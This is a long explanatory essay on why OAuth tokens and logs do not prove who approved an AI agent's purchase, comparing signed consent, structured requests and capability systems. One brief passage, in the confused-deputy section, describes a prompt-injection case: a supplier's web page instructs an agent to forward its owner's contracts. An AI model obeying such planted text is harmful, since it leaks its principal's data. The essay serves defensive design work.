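# Why access permissions do not prove who authorised an AI agent's action

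## Permission to act and proof of approval

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by operating other software, for example to book a flight, pay an invoice or change a customer record. To use that software, the agent presents a credential, most often a token under OAuth, a protocol that lets a person allow one application to act on their account at another service without sharing a password. The receiving system inspects the credential and allows or refuses the request, a decision called the access check.

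Proof of authorisation, unlike an access permission, is evidence that a named principal (the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts) approved a specific action, or approved limits within which the action falls. Those who want this proof are usually third parties, such as a bank, an auditor or a court, who did not run the access check and may review the action months later. Engineers have proposed three main ways to provide it. The token's issuer could keep better records, the request could carry the authority inside it, or the person could sign the approval.

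### An order for forty chairs

On Monday, Mara, a buyer, tells her agent to order up to 40 chairs for at most €6,000. On Wednesday, the agent orders 40 chairs at €145 each, €5,800 in total, from a supplier new to her firm. The supplier's ordering system checks the agent's token, accepts the order and logs it. The firm later denies having approved the order. The supplier can produce the log entry and the token, whose scope (the label for the operations it permits) is "orders.write".

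On Wednesday the supplier's system checked whether the request could proceed, and it may well have done so without any error. The dispute is about who approved this order, a separate question that the access check didn't cover. Conversely, an expired token would have stopped the order even if Mara had approved that exact order in person.

Much of the writing on this problem appears in Internet-Drafts, which are working papers for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth specifications. They lapse after six months, and an individual draft has no standing as a standard. One of them, *The Mandate JWT (MJWT) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026, version -01, 10 June), argues that existing credentials show what an agent may do, but that none show who authorised it or for which specific object. Sato is proposing a new credential, so has an interest in making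 this criticism, and "none" may be too strong, but the criticism is accurate for the token the supplier holds.

### Grant-layer authority and execution-layer evidence

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful terms for the difference between permission to act and proof of approval. It is an individual draft from China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC, and the terms appear in version -03, dated 25 August. Grant-layer authority is the set of permissions fixed at the time of authorisation, typically the scopes in an access token. It covers what an agent may do in principle. Execution-layer evidence is a verifiable record, generated at the moment of a specific critical action, that cryptographically proves the principal explicitly consented to the exact parameters of that action. In the draft's example, permission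 to book parks belongs to the grant layer, and proof that the user approved "Sunnyvale Park" for $25 on a given date belongs to the execution layer. The terms are very new. Neither appears in the 5 July version, and nobody is obliged to adopt them.

The chair order is a case of what Chen and colleagues call silent execution within a valid grant. An action within existing permissions doesn't trigger a new request for approval, so an expensive or irreversible action can run on valid authority even though no human approved it. Mara was not shown a consent screen on Wednesday.

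Taken literally, though, the definition of execution-layer evidence requires something that no agent working alone could provide. To give explicit consent to the concrete parameters, Mara would have to be at her desk on Wednesday, looking at the price and the supplier's name. That may be right for buying a house, but for chairs it removes most of the reason to have an agent. Chen and colleagues also allow for an alternative, in which constraints that the user approved earlier should stay attached to later actions so that somebody can check compliance at the time of execution. They add that existing mechanisms provide no common way to do this.

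### The gap between Monday and Wednesday

*Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026) is about that second route. It is an individual draft (version -00, 22 July) and carries a note that it does not represent IETF consensus. Yossif calls the moment of authorisation T0 and the moment of execution T1, which are Monday and Wednesday in the example. A valid credential at T1 shows that the caller holds authority that someone granted earlier. It does not show whether this order's quantity, price and supplier fall within the limits the principal set at T0, because nothing carries those limits forward.

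Yossif argues that human review does not naturally fill the gap, because an agent can execute thousands of actions and a person can bound only a handful. Requiring a human decision on every action defeats delegation, but without any human constraint, everything after T0 is unbounded. The limits set at T0 therefore have to be checkable at T1 without the principal. Yossif calls a signed set of such limits a mandate. An action that crosses a hard constraint is outside the mandate, while one that crosses an escalating constraint goes back to the principal for a decision. Mara's €6,000 limit would naturally be hard, while "ask me before using a new supplier" would be escalating and would have sent Wednesday's order back to her.

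The draft has no design in it, only six requirements for any design:

- **REQ-1, binding.** Cryptography must tie the parameters of the executed action to the constraints that the principal signed. Tying only the class of operation does not count, which rules out a bare "orders.write".
- **REQ-2, determinism.** A party other than the agent must be able to decide, without consulting the agent, whether the action lies within the mandate, and every verifier must reach the same verdict.
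- **REQ-3, failing closed.** If the action breaks a hard constraint, or nobody can verify the binding, the system must treat the action as unauthorised.
- **REQ-4, independent evidence.** An outsider must be able to verify the result from the evidence and the mandate alone, without trusting the executing system or sharing a secret with it.
- **REQ-5, neutrality.** The mechanism must not depend on one transport, agent framework or data format.
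- **REQ-6, escalation.** The mechanism should be able to return a boundary case to the principal without making the principal approve everything. This is the only one of the six that Yossif words as "should" rather than "must".

REQ-2 is harder to meet than it seems. A ceiling of €6,000 yields the same verdict everywhere only if the mandate also specifies whether tax and delivery count, and "chairs" does so only if someone has decided whether bar stools qualify. Mara gave her instruction in a sentence, which someone or something has to turn into testable limits. If the agent does it, the limits are partly the agent's own work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, lists among the open problems how to represent a natural-language task so that a receiving system can evaluate it without trusting the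 model that produced the representation. Yossif's requirements are best read as a specification that some design may or may not meet. Yossif, who submitted the draft from a company called Yuthent, has also written a companion draft on evidence at T1, and concedes that the companion does not carry the principal's earlier limits forward.

Authority can also end before the permissions do. If Mara leaves the firm on Tuesday, or cancels the purchase in an email that the agent never reads, the agent's limits are still in place on Wednesday but the authority behind them is gone. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* classes this as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, which means acting on a check whose result is out of date. An agent with no escalation path carries on when authority is lost halfway through a task, whereas a person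 would stop.

### Why a log is its keeper's assertion

The log line is weak evidence of approval, although it may look stronger than the supplier's other evidence because it can record the quantity, the price and the time. The system that executed the action also writes the log, after the fact, so each entry is, as Yossif argues, an assertion by that system about its own behaviour. The line can show an arbitrator that the supplier's system treated the order as authorised, but not that the system was right to do so. The arbitrator also has no way to tell a genuine line from one that a clerk typed into the database later.

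Better storage helps with part of this. Surapani and colleagues describe tamper-resistant logs that use append-only storage, include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it, and anchor copies in an outside ledger. If whoever keeps the log edits an old entry, the change leaves a visible break. But an entry that was false when the system wrote it stays false, and these protections make it harder to correct. Chen and colleagues reach a similar view using the example of a security agent that isolates an employee's laptop. They consider a plain log entry insufficient for forensic work and ask for a single verifiable artefact that binds together the agent's identity, the specific action, the policy that justified it and the time.

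Logs are still useful evidence, but an entry that hurts the log's keeper deserves more belief than one that helps. If the firm's own records showed Mara's instruction to the agent on Monday, the firm would struggle to explain why it had invented the entry. The supplier's log deserves less belief because it helps the supplier.

### Why a signature can convince an outsider

Cryptography has two common tools for checking a message without taking its holder's word for it, but only one of them works for an outsider. The one that doesn't is a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and a secret key that both sides share. Suppose the supplier and Mara's agent share a key *k*.

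1. The agent takes the text of the order, *m*, computes the code *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and sends both *m* and *t*.
2. The supplier computes MAC(*k*, *m*) for itself and compares the result with *t*.
3. The two match. Only two parties hold *k*, and the supplier knows that it did not make *t* itself, so it concludes that the agent did.
4. In the dispute, the supplier hands *m*, *t* and *k* to an arbitrator, who repeats the computation and also finds a match.

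The arbitrator can learn almost nothing from the match about who sent the order, because anyone who can check such a code could also have made it. The supplier held *k* as well, so it could have produced a valid code for this order, or for one of 400 chairs, with no agent involved. The supplier's own confidence rested on the fact that it had not made the code, which only the supplier knows.

A digital signature uses two keys. Mara keeps a private key, *sk*, and publishes a public key, *pk*, from which nobody can feasibly work out *sk*. To sign a text *m*, she computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* matches both that exact text and her key pair. If someone changes €145 to €154, the check fails. The supplier needs only *pk* to verify the signature and cannot use *pk* to make one, so the arbitrator can rule out forgery by the supplier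 without relying on the supplier's word.

The word "signature" can refer to either a shared-key code or a signature made with a private key. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), the standard behind many tokens, applies a shared-key code and then an RSA key pair to the same small payload, and uses the term "JWS Signature" for both results. To validate the shared-key version, the verifier repeats the original computation with the same key and checks for an exact match, as the supplier does above. An investigator who hears that a token is "signed" should first check the algorithm field in its header, which reads HS256 for the shared-key code and RS256 for RSA.

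Even a true signature does not by itself prove that Mara approved the order. The arbitrator also needs some reason to believe that *pk* is Mara's and that nobody else could use *sk*. If the agent holds *sk*, the signature shows only that the agent's key signed the order, which is not in dispute. Even if Mara signed the order herself, the signature would not show what she saw and understood when she signed.

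The supplier lacks non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having signed or sent something. The definition in *non-repudiation*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, concerns the holder of a key. It requires that a third party can verify the data's integrity and that it came from a specific entity in possession of the private key. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, adds that a *non repudiation service* supplies evidence that somebody can store and use if a party later denies a communication, but does not prevent the denial. IEEE's *non repudiation* points out that this evidence is not conclusive, because a signer whose private key was stolen did not authorise the signature.

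A signature alone may not be enough. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 1*, an application may also need a trusted time-stamp or a notary's assurance, and non-repudiation makes sense only within a defined security policy and legal environment. The part list in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Non-repudiation — Part 1* (2009) includes a separate part on symmetric techniques, so shared keys can also provide evidence. But a third party that both sides trust must then make or vouch for the authentication code, and an outsider has to rely on that party.

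### A five-part test

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should establish more than which credential an agent used. It should also establish whose authority is behind the call and what task it serves, how that authority reached the agent, which service the call will act on, what limits apply, and what an auditor will find afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe a case very close to Mara's, in which a procurement agent orders from a supplier that has no previous relationship with the buyer. The supplier has to establish which organisation operates the agent, whether the agent's authority covers this specific operation, which person it acts for, and whether anyone has since revoked that authority. These requirements, together with Yossif's demand for independent evidence, reduce to five questions that apply to any claim of authorisation.

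1. **Who approved?** The answer has to be a person or organisation. An account name or an agent's identifier is at best a lead.
2. **What exactly did they approve?** Either this action, or limits precise enough for someone to test the action against.
3. **When did they approve it, and did the approval still stand at execution?**
4. **Through whom did the authority pass?** This means every agent and intermediary between the principal and the action.
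5. **Can an outsider check the answers without trusting the system that executed the action?** Evidence that passes is portable: it keeps its force away from that system, and later.

Applied to the supplier's evidence, the test gives the following.

| Question | Log line | Token with "orders.write" |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | Whatever account or client name the supplier's system recorded | At most an account or client name; no decision by Mara |
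| What exactly? | The order as the supplier received it, not what Mara approved | A class of operations, with no quantity, price or supplier |
| When? | Wednesday, by the supplier's clock | At most the token's own dates; nothing about Monday's instruction |
| Through whom? | The last caller only | At most the client that used it; nothing about how Mara's instruction reached it |
| Can an outsider check? | No | Only if the issuer used a true signature, and then only that the issuer granted the scope |

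The second row is the most damaging for the supplier. The log and the token together do not link the order's details to a decision by Mara. The details in the log come from the supplier, and the token's permission would have covered 4,000 chairs as readily as 40. The order was in fact within her limits on quantity and price, but the supplier cannot show this because the limits exist only in her instruction to the agent.

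The firm is not much better off, because it cannot prove that nobody approved the order. Any logs it produces as evidence are also its own assertions. Since neither side can prove its account, the outcome may depend on which one has the burden of proof.

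## What an OAuth token proves, and the case for relying on its issuer

On Monday, Mara herself took part in the procedure that produced the supplier's token. OAuth defines four roles in that procedure. Mara is the account holder, and the agent is the client, the software that requests access. The authorisation server logs Mara in, records her consent and issues tokens. The resource server, here the supplier's ordering system, provides the function the agent needs.

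The supplier has never dealt with Mara's firm, so they need an issuer they both recognise. In this example, both belong to an online trading network that runs the authorisation server, and every member supplier accepts the server's tokens.

### From the consent screen to the order

1. **Request.** On Monday the agent opens the network's login page in Mara's browser. The request contains the agent's client identifier, the scope "orders.write" and a fingerprint of a random secret that the agent keeps to itself.
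2. **Consent.** Mara logs in. The screen reads "Purchasing Agent would like to place orders for you", and she clicks Allow.
3. **Code.** The authorisation server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
4. **Token.** The agent sends the code and the random secret straight to the authorisation server, which compares the secret with the fingerprint. This protection, PKCE, stops anyone who intercepted the code from using it. The agent receives an access token that lasts ten minutes and a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens over the following weeks.
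5. **Renewal.** On Wednesday the agent has chosen a supplier and uses the refresh token to get an access token for that supplier. Mara sees none of this.
6. **Order.** The agent sends the order for 40 chairs with the access token attached.
7. **Check.** The supplier's system verifies the token's signature with the network's public key. It confirms that the network issued the token for this supplier, that the token has not expired and that its scope is "orders.write". It accepts the order.

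Mara's limits of 40 chairs and €6,000 appear in none of these steps. She typed them to the agent and the authorisation server never received them, so the network has a record of her click on Monday but not of her limits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, gives this as a main reason why agents need new authorisation models. Conventional software acts on button clicks and form entries, which leave a clear, auditable grant of intent, while an agent has to interpret free text, images or a forwarded email thread.

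### What the token's fields assert

Decoded, the body of Wednesday's token might look like this, with short names where a real token would have web addresses for the issuer and the audience:

```json
{
  "iss": "trading-network",
  "sub": "account-4471",
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "aud": "chair-supplier",
  "scope": "orders.write",
  "auth_time": 1788775200,
  "iat": 1788962400,
  "exp": 1788963000,
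  "jti": "b81f07"
}
```

The field names follow RFC 9068, the IETF's standard layout for signed access tokens, and the times count seconds from the start of 1970.

| Field | What the network states | What the statement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The network issued this token | Its own act, which the signature confirms |
| sub | The grant belongs to account 4471, which is Mara's | Monday's login |
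| client_id | The token went to the software registered as "purchasing-agent" | The registration, and any key or secret the software used to identify itself |
| aud | The token is for this supplier | The agent's request on Wednesday |
| scope | The software may place orders | Mara's click on Monday and the network's own rules |
| auth_time | The account holder logged in on Monday at 10:00 UTC | The network's login record |
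| iat, exp | The token is valid on Wednesday from 14:00 to 14:10 UTC | The network's clock |
| jti | The token's serial number is b81f07 | The network's numbering |

The network makes all of these statements and signs them with its own private key. Mara has no key in this procedure. An arbitrator who verifies the signature learns that the network made the statements, and then has to decide whether to believe them. If a colleague had used Mara's unlocked laptop on Monday, the signature would still verify.

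The client_id field is less specific than it looks. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers at the IETF's San Francisco meeting discussed how OAuth client identifiers blur the distinction between a piece of software and a particular running copy of it. If a vendor sells the agent to 500 firms under one registration, "purchasing-agent" refers to all of their copies, and only the account number identifies Mara's.

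Nothing in the table concerns chairs, so this token would also have let through an order for 400 of them.

### Opaque tokens and signed tokens

Some authorisation servers issue opaque tokens, which are random strings that only the issuer can interpret. The supplier would send the string to the network's introspection service, which RFC 7662 defines, and would learn whether the token was active and usually also its account, client and scope. An arbitrator could not interpret the string, and asking the service three months later would not help, because RFC 7662 advises issuers to disclose nothing about an expired token except that it is inactive. The remaining evidence would be the network's internal records and the supplier's copy of the original response. The supplier could have fabricated that copy, unless the network signs its responses, as a later standard, RFC 9701, allows.

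A signed token is much better evidence. Anyone who has the network's public key can check it years later without help from the supplier or the network. So the claim that OAuth leaves no portable proof is too strong. Wednesday's token proves that the network stated, at 14:00, that this software had permission to place orders with this supplier for account 4471. It is also some evidence that Monday's consent still stood, because the network should have refused to renew the token if Mara had withdrawn consent on Tuesday. A firm that denied ever letting an agent place orders would have trouble explaining the token.

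The arbitrator needs the public key that the network was using in the week of the order. Issuers replace their signing keys from time to time and drop the old ones from their published lists, so somebody has to archive that key along with evidence that it belonged to the network that week. If the network instead protected its tokens with a shared-key authentication code, an outsider could not rely on them.

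A bigger problem is that nothing ties the token to the order. Only the supplier's log shows that they arrived in the same message. If the agent had used this token to buy two lamps, the supplier could present it with an invented order for 40 chairs, and the token's signature would still verify.

The token's value as evidence also depends on who issued it. If the supplier ran its own authorisation server, as many online services do, the signature would be the supplier's own and the token would add little to the log. If the buying firm's login system had issued the token, it would be even stronger evidence than one from the network, because the firm would be disputing its own signature. An emerging standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, partly achieves this by letting a company's login system confirm a user's identity to another organisation's authorisation server.

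### Handing a token over as evidence

The token in the example is a bearer token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for agents, points out that such a token has no cryptographic proof of possession, so any person or system that obtains a copy can use it. If the supplier emails the token to an auditor at 14:05, the auditor and anyone else who reads the mailbox can place orders on Mara's account.

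After the token expires at 14:10, the supplier's system refuses it, but its signature still verifies, so an arbitrator can safely receive the token and confirm that it was valid at the time of the order. If a token lasts a year, someone could misuse it at any point in that year unless it is revoked.

The audience field also limits the damage, because other members of the network will refuse a token meant for this supplier. If the audience were "all members", the supplier could use the token to place orders with other members as Mara's agent.

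Good security practice can leave the supplier with less evidence. NIST says that tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and the usual remedy is to keep them out of logs. A supplier that does so may have a log line and a serial number but no signature for the arbitrator to check. It could archive expired tokens separately, but OAuth does not require this.

### Why build on the issuer at all

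The network was the only party to Monday's approval besides Mara and the agent, and it had just logged her in. It has no stake in the price of chairs and did not execute the order, so its records pass the fifth question of the test, on outside checking. Mara does not have to look after a signing key, and she can withdraw her consent in one place.

Relying on the issuer can also protect privacy. Flanagan notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and worries that identifiers exchanged to build trust in agents will let services link one person's activities across contexts. An issuer can give Mara a different pseudonym in each supplier's token and keep the list of real names for disputes, whereas a document signed in her own name would reveal her identity to every supplier.

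South finds that OAuth 2.1, an update that consolidates OAuth and its security practices, works well for agents that act inside a single trust domain (systems under one administration) while the user is present. It may fall short when agents act across domains or asynchronously. The chair order passes between two companies and takes place two days after the consent, so South's endorsement does not extend to a case like Mara's.

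The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted way to connect language models to outside tools, already relies on OAuth. Its initial design had no authentication, and South recounts that its developers then settled on OAuth 2.1 with PKCE. The June 2025 revision of the protocol treats an MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, as an OAuth resource server. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server may not forward that token to another service. The revision leaves authorisation optional.

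The ban on forwarding is sound security, but it can leave the supplier with less evidence. If Mara's agent had reached the supplier through an MCP server run by a software company, that server could not have passed on the token with her account number and would have needed another credential for the supplier. The supplier might then hold a token that names only the software company. South found that this second login was not fully standardised in MCP and often relied on custom code. In 2025, MCP's approach to registration also let any client register itself, and the paper warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The client_id field in a token issued to one of them identifies nobody. A revision in November 2025 added an alternative in which the identifier points to a document that the client's maker publishes.

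### What NIST heard

NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) was open for public comment from 5 February to 2 April. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST proposed a demonstration project that would use commercially available technology and produce a practical guide for enterprises.

NIST received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, when it asked about a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports this from a talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work. Galluzzo said the community was divided over whether standards should be evolutionary or revolutionary, with the evolutionary camp larger. The article gives no figures for the two camps. The respondents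 were also not a random sample, since people who work with existing identity standards had the most reason to reply.

Two companies' submissions illustrate the split. Khoury and Cerda, in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, strongly support applying existing standards such as OAuth. SpruceID wants authorisation policies to be signed, portable artefacts that different systems can validate independently, which it considers a significant improvement on setting permissions separately for each resource.

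NIST favours building on existing standards, which its August post describes as the foundation for future agent protocols. On 27 October it published ten design principles, under which an agent should be traceable to whoever launched it and should leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

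### Structured requests: a price known at consent, and a price found later

"Orders.write" is the least informative part of the supplier's token, and Rich Authorization Requests, a published IETF standard (RFC 9396), can replace it with something more specific. The client sends the authorisation server a structured description of the access it wants, either instead of a scope or alongside one. Suppose that Mara had already known the supplier and the price on Monday. The agent could have asked for this:

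```json
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "supplier": "chair-supplier",
  "item": "office chair",
  "quantity": 40,
  "unit_price_eur": 145
}
```

RFC 9396 requires only the "type" field and suggests a few others. The operators of each service define the rest, so the network and its suppliers would first have to agree on what a "purchase_order" contains. The network would then show Mara these details, record her approval and copy them into the signed token. On Wednesday the supplier's system could compare the order with the token and refuse 41 chairs, or a price of €146. In the dispute, the arbitrator could read the supplier, quantity and price in a statement signed by a company that isn't a party to the dispute. The arbitrator would still have to trust that the network showed Mara the same details that it signed.

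But Mara did not know the supplier or the price on Monday. The agent could have requested limits instead, such as a maximum of 40 chairs and €6,000, because a service can define fields for those too. Mara would also see how the agent had translated her sentence into limits and could correct them before clicking Allow.

The limits in a token apply only to that token, so the agent could get one for the chair supplier and another for a competitor, then order 40 chairs from each at €145. Each supplier would find its order within the limits, but the firm would owe €11,600 for 80 chairs. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total, but in ordinary OAuth the network does not learn which orders the suppliers accepted. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, which cap the total of separately permitted actions, among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

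One answer is to enforce the limit at a service that every purchase passes through. For an agent that buys a flight, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) advises against putting the card number and budget in the agent's prompt. It recommends that the agent buy through specific booking services that store the card securely and can enforce an explicit spending limit. If the trading network took the orders itself, it could apply Mara's €6,000 limit to all of them together. But it would then also be executing the orders, so its records would no longer come from an outsider.

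The agent could instead wait until Wednesday and ask for approval once it had a supplier and a price. In the picnic example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant gets its instruction on Monday, finds a park on Tuesday and then asks Alice for permission to book. Her consent screen lists "parks.book" and "calendar.write". She may not remember why an application is asking to book a park, and she can grant or deny the request but can't ask which park it is or whether there is a fee. A structured request would show "Sunnyvale Park" and $25 on the screen, but it would still lack a verifiable link to Monday's instruction. Chen and colleagues also want this link, but OAuth has no standard for it.

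For the chairs, the network could send the supplier's name, the quantity and the price to Mara's phone. An OpenID standard called CIBA already defines how an authorisation server can ask for approval on a separate device. If Mara agreed, the resulting token would be as informative as the one in the known-price case. The interruption is probably justified for a €5,800 purchase from an unfamiliar supplier, but not for a box of paper clips. NIST warns that if agents ask too often, people learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability the approval was meant to provide.

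### Tying the order to the agent

Even with a structured token, only the supplier's log links the token to the order. Several extensions strengthen that link with signatures by the agent or by the systems that handle its request.

RFC 9449, known as DPoP, binds a token to a key. The agent holds a private key, and the network puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. With every request, the agent sends a short signed proof that covers the time, a unique number, a fingerprint of the token, the address it is calling and the type of operation. A thief who copies the token cannot make new proofs, so the supplier could give an auditor a live token without letting the auditor place orders.

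The proof does not cover the content of the request. For the chair order, it would show that the agent's key signed a submission to the supplier's order address at 14:02, but the same proof would fit an order for 400 chairs. DPoP addresses the theft problem that NIST raises, but it does little to settle a dispute over quantity or price.

Signing the messages themselves goes further. FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, an OpenID Foundation specification for high-value services such as banking, is designed to support non-repudiation. It covers signing authorisation requests, authorisation responses and introspection answers. If the agent signed Monday's request for a limit of 40 chairs, its operator could not later claim that it had asked for 50. A separate FAPI working group document covers signing the calls to a service, using RFC 9421, the IETF's general method for signing web messages.

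With signed calls, the agent would sign a fingerprint of the order text, and the supplier could no longer change €145 to €154 or present a token from a purchase of lamps as evidence for chairs. The supplier would also sign its confirmation, so the firm could prove what the supplier had accepted. Of the extensions to OAuth, this one improves the log the most. But all the new signatures come from the agent, the network and the supplier, while Mara's part is still a click that the network recorded.

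Transaction tokens, a specification under development in the IETF's OAuth group, cover what happens inside one organisation after a request arrives. The supplier's ordering system might pass the order to separate programs for pricing, credit and the warehouse. A token service inside the supplier issues a short-lived signed token containing the caller's identity and the transaction details, and each program passes it on unchanged. The warehouse can then confirm that the order is for 40 chairs and came in under account 4471, and a compromised pricing program cannot change the quantity to 400 without being detected.

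This helps the supplier's engineers and internal auditors, but the supplier signs these tokens for use within its own trust domain, so an outside arbitrator has little more reason to believe them than to believe the log. A transaction token from the buying firm's purchasing system that linked Mara's instruction to the outgoing order would be better evidence, because it would be the firm's own statement and would support the supplier.

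### Consent records, and tokens that name both user and agent

OAuth defines how software obtains a token, but it leaves the issuer to decide what format to use for recording what the person saw at consent and how long to keep that record. A useful record of Monday's consent would include Mara's account, how she logged in, the time, the exact text and details on the screen, and any later withdrawal. It would also list the serial numbers of tokens issued under the grant, so that an arbitrator could trace Wednesday's token back to the screen. The network could sign the record at once and have an outside service time-stamp it, so that later changes could be detected.

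A separate grant for each task would make permission easier to withdraw. Chen and colleagues object that OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, cancels a single token, so Alice cannot cancel everything connected with the picnic in one command. This is a little harsh, because RFC 7009 advises a server that cancels a refresh token to also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. If the agent had held a grant for the chairs alone, Mara could have ended it on Tuesday with one request, without affecting the agent's other work. A supplier that checks signatures without contacting the network might still accept an existing access token, but for ten minutes at most.

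The record must also distinguish Mara from her agent. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and calls for "on-behalf-of" flows, in which the agent proves its delegated scope and remains identifiable as a separate party. An agent that logs in with Mara's password leaves a record of Mara placing the order. The example token avoids this with separate account and client fields, and further fields can identify later agents in a chain.

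South and colleagues propose a fuller credential that extends OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect. It would contain the agent's unique identity and properties, its permissions and their contextual restrictions, information about the user, and signatures. Third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions an action requires. For the chair order, the credential would identify the particular copy of the agent that Mara used, rather than just "purchasing-agent", and the restrictions could include her limits.

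It would not settle the dispute by itself. South and colleagues allow the link to the human to run through an email account, so the evidence of who approved the order may be only as reliable as Mara's inbox is secure. They define auditability as the ability of all parties to verify that claims, credentials and attributes remain unaltered. An unaltered token that contains only "orders.write" can meet that definition and still give the arbitrator no information about the chairs.

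Even with all these extensions, the arbitrator depends on the network having kept the consent record and being willing to produce it. The network is neutral in a dispute about the price of chairs, but less neutral in one about its own consent screen. If Mara says the screen never showed her the limits, the network designed that screen and also holds the record of what it displayed.

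## What a capability proves, and the case for authority carried in the request

Every OAuth remedy depends on the trading network, because the permission exists in the network's records and the token only indicates it. An older approach to security engineering puts the authority in the request itself. It is based on the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Anyone who presents a capability may use the resource, and the receiving system does not need to look up who they are.

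Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a paper about running several programs on one computer. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a file, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program picks an entry by its position in the list and cannot write entries of its own, so it can reach only the objects that somebody gave it.

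The usual alternative to a capability is an access control list, which belongs to the resource and names the people or programs that may use it. *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville's post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), compares the two with ways of sharing a Google document. The owner can add named people, as with an access control list, or send out a link that works for anyone who has it, as with a capability.

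### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is Norm Hardy's 1988 story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user was not allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system opened it and the output destroyed the billing data.

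The access check worked as intended. The compiler was acting for two parties, the operators and the user, and had no way to specify to the operating system whose permission it was using for each file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. If users had to hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name, the trick would fail, because this user had no capability for the billing file.

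An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it reads a stranger's text while holding its owner's permissions. A supplier's web page could contain an instruction to forward Mara's contracts, and the agent could do so because it has access to her mailbox. Deville retells a version by Alan Karp, a longtime capability researcher, in which Alice asks a backup service to copy X to Y and later names Z, which belongs to someone else, as the destination. A service that relies on its own broad permissions overwrites Z, but one that can use only the permissions Alice hands over, to read X and write Y, cannot.

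*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes the general case by rejecting three common beliefs: that access lists and capabilities are formally equivalent, that capability systems cannot confine a program, and that nobody can revoke a capability. The two seem equivalent because both can be drawn as the same table of users and resources, with access lists as the columns and capabilities as the rows. But the table leaves out how a program indicates which permission it is using, which is where Hardy's compiler failed. To keep a capability revocable, an owner can give out a reference to a small forwarding program instead of the object, then switch the forwarder off later.

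The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) announced in *Notice of New Thread*. Twelve years later, Frantz (2015) was still answering critics in a mailing-list post that shared the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*. One of them, Jerry Leichter, liked the paper but thought it "cheats a bit" by meeting each complaint about capabilities with a new extension. That criticism applies less well to the forwarder, which any capability system can run, than to accountability, which needs extra machinery.

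### What possession leaves open

Capabilities remove the confused deputy problem because the system no longer checks who is calling, but in a dispute the arbitrator will want to know that first. Suppose Mara's agent had held a bare capability for placing orders on her firm's account. The supplier could show only that someone who held it ordered 40 chairs. The holder could have been her agent, another agent that received a copy, or a thief. Deville reports an analogy from Andor Kesselman, a co-founder of the Agentic Internet Workshop: if a car key passes through several hands and someone crashes the car, the owner cannot prove who was driving. Wednesday's OAuth token was better evidence because it at least contained an account number and a client name.

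A rule against passing the capability on would not help much. The holder can always make requests on someone else's behalf or share its key, so a ban tends to hide the sharing instead of stopping it.

### Horton: a name on every reference

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, by Miller, Donnelley and Karp, proposed an answer in 2007 with a protocol called Horton. The paper starts from the premise that a system can leave misuse to be dealt with afterwards only if it has limited the damage in advance. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they can read the page history but not change it. But dealing with misuse afterwards also requires knowing whom to hold responsible.

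Suppose Mara's purchasing agent has placed the order and needs a freight agent from another company to book a delivery slot. In a plain capability system, the purchasing agent would pass on its reference to the order record, and the supplier could not tell the two agents' requests apart. In Horton, every reference between two parties runs through a proxy on the caller's side and a stub on the receiver's side. Each is a small program labelled with the identity of the party at the other end.

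1. The purchasing agent sends the freight agent a request that includes its reference to the order record. Its proxy intercepts the request.
2. The proxy asks the supplier's stub to introduce the freight agent, and supplies that agent's public identity, which works like a public key.
3. The stub creates a second stub for the same order record and labels it with the freight agent's identity. The supplier will hold the freight agent responsible for whatever arrives there.
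4. The supplier's side seals the new reference so that only the freight agent can open it. Otherwise the purchasing agent could use it and leave the freight agent to take the blame.
5. The sealed reference reaches the freight agent by way of the purchasing agent. The freight agent's side opens it, confirms that it came from the supplier, and builds its own proxy.
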